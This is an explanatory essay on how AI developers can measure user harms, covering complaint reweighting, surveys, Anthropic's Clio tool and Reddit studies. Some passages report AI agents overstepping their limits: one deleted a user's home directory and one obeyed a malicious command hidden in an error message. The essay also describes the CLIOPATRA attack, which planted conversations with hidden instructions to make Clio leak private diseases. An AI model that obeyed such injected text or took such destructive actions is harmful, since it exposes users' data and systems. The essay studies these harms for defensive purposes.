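If the company knew the chance that a harmed user complains, it could estimate how many people were harmed by dividing the number of complaints by that chance. If the chance is 0.002, one complaint gives an estimate of 500 people harmed. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting.

The estimate is very noisy from week to week, because zero, one or two complaints give estimates of 0, 500 or 1,000 people. Averaging over 20 weeks would reduce the random variation to about 110 people either way, but it wouldn't reveal or reduce an error in the assumed chance that a harmed user complains. If that chance were 0.05% instead of 0.2%, each complaint would represent 2,000 people.

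A company is more likely to know its users' ages or countries than their chance of complaining. Suppose people under 18 make up 10% of its users but send 2% of its complaints. Counting each of their complaints five times, and everyone else's slightly less than once, would give each age group its proper share. This works if the under-18s who complain have similar problems to those who don't. If the ones most attached to a companion chatbot never complain, weighting will miss their problems and only give more weight to what other under-18s report, such as trouble logging in.

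Every form of reweighting needs some harmed people in each group to complain, because zero complaints multiplied by any weight is still zero. It also needs data from outside the complaints. Researchers could estimate the under-reporting of drug reactions only because they had other records of the patients, and an AI developer needs a similar independent count.

Comparing complaints with survey responses may be unreliable, because neither gives a representative sample. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) explains that satisfied and dissatisfied users click a feedback button more often than neutral ones. A survey request brings in some people who would never have clicked and annoys others. A difference between complaints and survey responses may therefore come from how the company asked for feedback.

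### Asking users later

A survey can still reach people who would never complain. Claude's users rated potentially distorting conversations well at first but badly once they had acted on them and regretted it, so a survey sent a week later might reveal harms that a thumbs rating misses. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Satisfaction surveys miss harmful false beliefs, because someone who thinks ChatGPT exposed a plot against them will still be satisfied a week later. A better survey would ask about events, such as whether the user had stopped taking a medicine, ended a relationship or spent a large sum after talking to the assistant. Some of these decisions will have been good ones, so a person would have to follow up on the answers.

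Detecting rare harms also requires large surveys. If the invented company has a million weekly users, the 500 people suffering the grave harm make up 0.05% of them. A survey with 10,000 answers would include about five of these people. If one user in ten responds, the company has to send 100,000 invitations to get that many answers, and the people in the most trouble may be the least likely to respond.

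The company could find more cases with the same number of survey invitations by sending more of them after conversations on riskier subjects, such as personal advice. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The company would have to correct for the uneven sampling before estimating the total number of cases.

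OpenAI also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try new models and give feedback before launch. This could catch obvious flattery, but the testers would be self-selected, much like users who complain, and keen users of a chatbot may be especially ready to like it.

### Hearing from relatives

Friends and relatives can also complain, as the Utah mother did when she complained to the FTC about her son. Suppose 2% of the relatives of people suffering the grave harm would report it if they could find a form. The chance that a case produces a complaint would rise from 0.2% to about 2.2%, and expected complaints would rise from one a week to 11. The company would reach 20 complaints in under two weeks instead of 20 weeks.

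Those percentages are guesses. Some users also have nobody who would notice a change in them. In about a quarter of conversations where users showed moderate or severe dependence on Claude, the user had lost or rejected other sources of support. Other users hide how much they use a chatbot. Relatives' reports would probably work best for sudden, visible changes such as delusions, and worst for isolated people.

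Relatives also seldom have a copy of the conversation. A company can't show them what an adult user wrote, and may not be able to tell which account a report concerns. It could still use the report as a lead. If a parent writes that the chatbot told their son to stop taking his medication, staff can ask the model similar questions without opening anyone's account.

### Sampling conversations with Clio

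Sampling conversations directly removes the need for anyone to complain. Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio, which Sharma and colleagues used in their study. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads each conversation in a sample and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted the assistant to do.
2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers so that similar answers have similar numbers, and a standard method called k-means groups them.
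3. A language model writes a title and a short description for each group.
4. The software arranges the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

The groups resemble a topic model's themes, but Clio forms them from the meaning of summaries instead of word counts. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio put 94% into the right broad category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. At that rate, processing ten million a week would cost a company about $4,900 a week.

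Clio has found problems that users had no reason to report. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the scores with the flags from Anthropic's automatic safety classifiers. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups. Where they differed, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text that users had asked for.

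Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare harms, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Suppose the 500 people suffering the grave harm each have one harmful conversation in a week when there are ten million conversations in total. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 12 of the harmful ones, and the grouping step could easily place them in a larger group about health or relationships.

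A developer can instead name the harm in advance and have a model check each conversation for it, as Sharma and colleagues did. False alarms then become the main problem. If the model flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations, it would produce 250 false alarms alongside the 12 real cases.

If people checked those 262 conversations, though, the company could estimate the complaint rate needed for reweighting. Twelve cases in a 2.5% sample suggest about 500 in total, and one complaint from 500 cases is a rate of about 0.2%. The company could repeat this check every few months for each serious harm it knew about, and use complaints to track the harm between checks.

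Complaints would still add information about what happens after a chat ends, which Clio can't observe. The user with the blood thinner might have thanked the assistant and left, and only the later complaint mentioned the pharmacist. Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual distortion are too low because people who regret following Claude's advice may never go back to say so. They also studied each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a person who became dependent over several months.

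### What privacy costs

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and debts, so a system that reads their conversations creates a privacy risk. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, four measures protect users. The first summary leaves out private details, and the software discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. The group descriptions also leave out private details, and a final model removes any group that still contains them.

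For safety work, Anthropic switches off Clio's minimum group size and final check, and can also trace results back to individual accounts. This makes Clio better at finding rare harms but weakens privacy. Anthropic restricts access to a few authorised staff.

The protections for research may also fail. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a copy of Clio running on the researchers' own computers. They assumed an attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom and wanted to learn their disease. If Clio discards groups smaller than 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations that resemble the target's, so the group survives only if the target's conversation joins it. The planted text also contains hidden instructions for the model to include the disease in the group's description. On artificial medical conversations, the attack revealed the disease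 in up to 65% of cases, and the final privacy check often failed to detect the leak. When the attacker was confident of the answer, it was almost never wrong.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) describes, researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations but received only group descriptions and totals. A team at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

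The two sides disagree about whether this answers the attack. Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical because an outsider wouldn't know when a study was collecting data or what it was about, and most planted conversations wouldn't be sampled. Annamalai and colleagues reply that opening the tool to outside researchers lets more people know these details, including the researchers' acquaintances, and that the audit didn't test for this. The attack has worked only on a copy, so the present risk to Claude's users is probably small, but the attack shows that the protections can fail together.

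Privacy also makes it harder to notice when a badly worded question has produced misleading groups, because nobody reads the original conversations in research use. Anthropic warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will always name one, and that group descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". A developer who graded severity from these descriptions could overstate a harm that complaints had understated. Anthropic recommends letting the model answer that it found nothing notable.

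After the audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group for future studies. A higher minimum makes people harder to identify but also hides rarer harms from outside researchers. If a harm appears in one of every 20,000 conversations, researchers need a sample of a million to get a group of 50, even if the software groups every case correctly. A minimum of 500 would require ten million.

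## Language models in place of topic models: Google's study of Reddit posts

A company can now sort complaints by meaning without fitting a topic model. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Jacqueline Rowe and colleagues, most of them at Google, used a language model to find harms from AI in 5.7 million Reddit posts and sort them into categories not chosen in advance. They spent about $3,500 on computing. The categories are readable and detailed, but the method tends to lose rare harms, much as topic models do, and doesn't rank harms by severity. A statistical model is still useful for that ranking if it works from a language model's labels instead of word counts.

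### From 5.7 million posts to 47 subcategories

Rowe and colleagues first sampled Reddit posts from May and June 2026 and chose the 1,000 communities with the highest share of posts about AI harms. They collected posts of at least 50 words from these communities, going back to January 2025. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite then processed them in five stages:

1. Filter the posts, keeping those about harm from AI, which left 575,000.
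2. Code six features of each post: who was harmed, who was using the AI, why the author was posting, how severe the author seemed to think the harm was, what kind of data was involved, and which AI capability was responsible.
3. Summarise the harm in two or three sentences.
4. Build the categories. The model extracted short concepts from each summary, such as "API token leaks", and merged them in batches of 200 until about 43,000 remained. A single prompt then gave it the 20,000 most common and asked for a two-level list, which came out as 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
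5. Assign each post to every subcategory that directly describes it, if the model's stated certainty is at least 70%.

Two researchers checked samples from each stage:

| Stage | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 100 posts | Precision 0.70, recall 0.97 |
| Six features | 94 labels | 86% correct |
| Summaries | 100 summaries | 93% factual, 96% complete |
| Categories | 24 risks in MIT's AI Risk Repository | 13 covered, 8 partly covered, 3 missing |
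| Assignment | 129 labels on 60 posts | 89.2% correct |

The last figure is uncertain because the two researchers agreed on only 71.7% of the assignments before discussing them. They also checked only the labels that the model had assigned, so the 89.2% doesn't show how many labels the model missed. The sample for severity was only eight posts.

The filter's recall is probably well below 0.97. The researchers checked 50 posts that the filter kept and 50 that it rejected. The published figures imply that 35 of the kept posts and one of the rejected posts were about AI harms. But the filter rejected nine times as many posts as it kept. If one in 50 of all the rejected posts was about harms, the filter lost about 104,000 such posts and kept about 402,000, for a recall of roughly 80%. Because this estimate relies on a single wrongly rejected post, the true recall could be anywhere from about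 42% to 99%.

### Where a rare harm drops out

Keeping only the 20,000 most common concepts excluded about 23,000 others. The 575,000 posts yielded 4.9 concepts each on average, or 2.8 million mentions in total, so no excluded concept can have had more than about 140 mentions. If the frequencies follow the pattern usual in language, where the hundredth most common item is about a hundredth as common as the first, the cut-off was nearer 12 mentions, which is low for a collection of this size.

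Fitting 20,000 concepts into 47 subcategories probably loses much more. Each subcategory covers about 425 concepts on average, and even the smallest, on plagiarism, has 1,324 posts, or 0.23% of the total. In the invented company's week of complaints, medication advice made up 0.30% and conversations about suicide only 0.09%. Rowe and colleagues found posts on several subjects missing from their list, such as AI welfare, but too few to justify adding those subjects.

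The list has no subcategory for bad medical advice. A long post about ibuprofen and blood thinners would probably fall under "Factual Hallucinations and Confabulations", a subcategory of 28,238 posts that also covers invented sources and false historical events. The study would exclude the original complaint because it has 25 words and the minimum is 50.

The largest category is user frustration, which covers 45% of the posts. A post can have several labels, so some of these posts also describe serious harm, but almost 100,000 have the label for minor annoyances. "Severe Mental Health Crises and Self-Harm Facilitation" has 5,393 posts, which makes it the 39th largest of the 47 subcategories.

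In *Discovery-Oriented Faceting*, Li (2026) argues that summaries and topic models both hide unusual content, and proposes ranking categories by distinctiveness instead of size. In four subject areas, this brought up very different content. But a distinctive category may be harmless. For safety, a developer could grade severity first and build a separate list from only the severe complaints, so that 4,410 complaints about logging in wouldn't hide a rare danger.

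### Three trends over 18 months

Posts about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer or accounts, rose steeply in early 2026 as these tools spread. One user reported that an agent had deleted their home directory. Another described a coding agent that hit an installation error and ran a malicious command hidden in the error message, giving a hacker access to the computer.

Complaints about exaggerated claims for AI grew more steadily. Many came from employees whose managers did not understand what AI tools could do but ordered them to use the tools anyway. The employees then had to correct the output.

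Posts about grief over lost AI companions numbered 8,477, about 1.5% of the total, and came in spikes. The largest spikes were in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Smaller spikes followed changes at Character.AI, a companion app.

The way Rowe and colleagues chose communities may exaggerate the growth. A community that began discussing dangerous agents in spring 2026 could qualify, while one that discussed some other harm throughout 2025 and then went quiet might not. They also had no usage figures, so they couldn't tell whether agents had become more dangerous or were just being used more.

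### "From months to days"

Rowe and colleagues say their method cuts the time needed to detect harms "from months to days". They reason that users can post as soon as something goes wrong, while incidents enter databases only after news reports or other documents appear. They didn't measure the difference by comparing the date of any signal on Reddit with the date of a matching database entry. They leave linking their results to incident databases for future work, along with the question of whether users' worries reliably precede actual harm.

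Their best evidence is that grief posts rose within days of each product change. But OpenAI chose the dates of those changes and briefly restored GPT-4o in August 2025 after users objected, so it evidently already knew about the problem. The researchers also ran their analysis in August 2026, a year after the first spike, with categories built from all 18 months of posts. Like the travel-app study, this shows that the posts contained the signal, but not that anyone would have recognised it at the time.

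A fair test would build the categories only from earlier posts and check them against later incidents. The researchers may already be able to make a first attempt, because their cost table includes a separate set of categories built from 12 months of posts. If those posts are from 2025, anyone with access to the categories could check whether they already included runaway agents.

### Risks that users report for seven chatbots

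*Towards Trustworthy AI*, the 2025 study in which safety made up only 6.39% of reported risks, used a language model together with a topic model. GPT-4.1-mini analyzed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. It wrote a short description of each risk and assigned the risk to one of seven categories from NIST, the US standards agency. Its choice of category matched the researchers' on 87% of 200 test items.

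This produced 25,938 different descriptions, which the researchers grouped with BERTopic, a newer kind of topic model. Like Anthropic's Clio, BERTopic turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and groups texts with similar embeddings. It then picks out the words that distinguish each group. Hossain and colleagues also used it on their app reviews, partly because it had outperformed LDA on short texts in earlier comparisons. Extracting a description first should also help with complaints that include a pasted chat, because the topic model then processes one line about the risk instead of, for example, 3,000 words about recipes.

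On average, 61.3% of a chatbot's reported risks concerned whether its answers were valid and reliable. The researchers also compared each chatbot's mix of risks with the overall mix, much as drug regulators compare side effects. Safety was over-represented for ChatGPT, privacy for Gemini, and "secure and resilient" for Claude. Claude's result came largely from complaints about unstable service, although the category's name suggests hacking. The BERTopic groups revealed this distinction, which categories chosen in advance can hide.

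The share of complaints about a given harm depends heavily on where researchers collect them. Emotional reliance made up 0.47% of the risks in this study, while addiction and dependency appeared in 3.3% of the posts that Rowe and colleagues collected. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, put the share at 14.85%, but they studied two communities devoted to AI dangers and chatbot addiction. The studies also define the harm differently, and none of these figures is an estimate of how many chatbot users become dependent.

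### Do people learn more from a language model's topics?

Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, tested how well tools help people understand a large collection of texts. In the study, 120 people answered questions about either bills in the US Congress or 2,000 artificial science-fiction plots, before and after using one of four tools. One group used LDA. Two others used TopicGPT and LLooM respectively, in which a language model writes the topics by itself. The last group used BASS, which suggests topics for the user to accept or change.

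People generally gave better answers with any of the tools, and automatic scores differed little between tools. On both collections, however, human judges preferred the answers of people who had used BASS, and on the bills they preferred all three language-model tools to LDA. TopicGPT did badly on the science-fiction plots, producing one broad topic, "Science and Technology", with three subtopics.

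BASS did best overall at putting documents into the right groups, and LDA did better than TopicGPT and LLooM, in which a language model works by itself. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings match, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. On the bills, BASS scored 0.45, LDA 0.27, TopicGPT 0.23 and LLooM 0.16. On the plots, BASS and LDA both scored 0.18, TopicGPT 0.14 and LLooM 0.11. A clearly named topic can therefore still contain many complaints that don't belong in it.

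Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to guess the topics in each collection without showing it any documents. More than 95% of its guesses about the bills were correct, but none of its guesses about the science fiction were. TopicGPT's good results on the bills may therefore come partly from what the model already knew about Congress. Similarly, a model could be good at finding harms that its training data discuss but describe an unforeseen harm in familiar terms. The models in this test were much weaker than today's, so overly broad topics are probably less of a problem now, but it is harder to know whether models still favour familiar subjects.

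### Head-to-head tests from 2026

No published test seems to compare a supervised topic model with a language model on complaints graded for severity. Several studies from 2026 compare related methods on other texts.

*Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) tested repeatability on 12,747 posts about how the QAnon conspiracy theory had damaged relationships. The researchers ran each method three times with 50 topics and measured how well the groupings matched. BERTopic scored 0.87 on the adjusted Rand index, a method based on GPT-4o-mini scored 0.53, and LDA scored 0.14. Three runs on one collection are limited evidence, but they weaken the argument that a company should keep LDA because language models are unpredictable. However, a company can apply the same fitted topic model for years, while it may have to replace another firm's language model when that firm retires it.

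*In your own words* (Wang, Saperstein and Pierson, 2026) compared methods on short texts in which 1,004 people described their race, gender and sexual orientation in two or three sentences each. LDA produced many themes that were incoherent or applied to a single person. BERTopic left out a substantial share of the responses, and TopicGPT lumped most of the responses about race and gender into a few broad themes.

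Their own method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites an embedding as a set of features. Only a few features are active in any one text, so each tends to represent a single idea. A language model then describes each feature in words and marks which responses express it. When people repeated this marking for 24 themes, the median kappa was 0.65. With 32 themes, the method missed ideas found in 1% to 10% of responses, including experiences of discrimination. Doubling the number of themes recovered many of these ideas but also produced duplicates.

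The closest modern relative of a supervised topic model is in Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*. It also starts from sparse-autoencoder features, then uses a lasso to choose the ones that best predict an outcome. To keep common subjects from dominating, Xu and colleagues subtract each subject's average from the features and the outcome:

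z̃ = z − z̄(g) and ỹ = y − ȳ(g)

Here z is a feature's strength in a document, y is the outcome, and z̄(g) and ȳ(g) are their averages within subject g. They also give more weight to documents on rare subjects. For complaints, the outcome could be the severity grade. The method would then look for what separates severe medication complaints from mild ones, instead of finding that medication complaints are more severe than log-in complaints.

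They tested this on two artificial collections of bill summaries with known differences. The table gives F-scores for recovering the differences in the subjects of interest, as those subjects became rarer in one collection:

| Method | Subjects at 50% | Subjects at 35% | Subjects at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model, with the subjects named | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Lasso on features | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
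| Lasso, adjusted and reweighted by subject | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Random baseline | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Direct prompting and the plain lasso both got much worse as the subjects became rarer, and the plain lasso ended up no better than the random baseline. Only the adjusted lasso avoided this drop. It needs someone to name the subjects, but not the differences within them. Reweighting also gives a few complaints too much influence when a subject is very rare. In the invented week, each of the 31 medication complaints would count as much as 142 log-in complaints, so one wrong severity grade could change the result.

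### Reasons to drop the topic model

A language model can grade the severity of each complaint separately, even an unusual one like the Utah mother's. Once every complaint has a grade, the company can use the grades to decide what to read first, and it needs themes only to count related complaints and look for a common cause.

At the prices Rowe and colleagues paid, running all 10,460 weekly complaints through every stage would cost about $20, so cost is no longer a good reason to avoid this. People would need almost 700 hours to read the same complaints at four minutes each.

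A language model also needs fewer examples. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* found that supervised topic models were unreliable with few documents, but that a language-model alternative still worked and could use sentiment as well as word frequencies. However, a "theme" from a language model has no exact mathematical definition, which makes it harder to prove anything about the results.

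### Reasons to keep part of it

LDA takes little compute to run alongside newer methods, and it may find themes they miss. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) ran LDA and BERTopic on Reddit posts about AI in education. LDA found four topics with no BERTopic counterpart, including anxiety about losing jobs to AI. BERTopic separated discussions of the law degree called an LLM from those about large language models, which LDA couldn't do. A company could have a person look at any LDA theme that has no match in the language model's list. Most would probably be noise, but checking a few each week would take little time.

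Combining language models with topic models doesn't always help. In *Semantic-Augmented Latent Topic Modeling with LLM-in-the-Loop*, Hong, Zhang and Jiang (2025) used a language model to choose LDA's starting point and got worse results than with the usual methods. Using it to correct the finished topics raised their coherence by 5.86%. Building a topic model on a language model's internal features may be more promising. According to *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), such topic models match older ones on standard tests and do clearly better on short and abstract texts, the two kinds of complaint that word-count models handle worst.

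The regression is most worth keeping. A language model could mark each complaint with every subcategory that applies, and an ordinal regression could estimate how much each label raises the severity grade. This gives a ranked list with a coefficient for each harm, and anyone can recalculate a complaint's score from its labels. Labels would also avoid diluted theme shares, because a 3,000-word complaint with one dangerous passage about medication would get the full medication label instead of a 0.7% share. The labels can be wrong, so people would still have to check a sample. *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025) describes a similar division of work. A language model answers set questions about each text, a simpler statistical model draws the general conclusions, and the system stores the source of each answer for auditors.

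Rowe and colleagues have much of what they need to rank themes by severity, since most posts have at least one subcategory and all have a severity code. But the code records how severe the poster seemed to think the harm was, so a post by someone grateful to a chatbot for confirming a delusion would probably score low. A developer should have the model grade the actual harm rather than the poster's view of it.

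The developer would then have to test the order of the list. Prakash (2026), in *Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic*, suggests having experts grade a sample from each group and calculating normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure of ranked lists. The simplest form of NDCG divides each item's severity by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides that sum by the sum for a perfect order.

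Suppose the invented company's five themes have true severities of 3 for suicide, 2 for medication advice, 1 for wrong answers, and 0 for subscription price and log-in trouble. A perfect order scores 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 4.76. If the list puts suicide last and keeps the others in order, it scores 2 + 0.63 + 1.16 = 3.79, and the NDCG is 3.79 / 4.76 = 0.80. That score could look good even though the most dangerous theme is at the bottom, so the developer should also record the rank of each critical theme separately.
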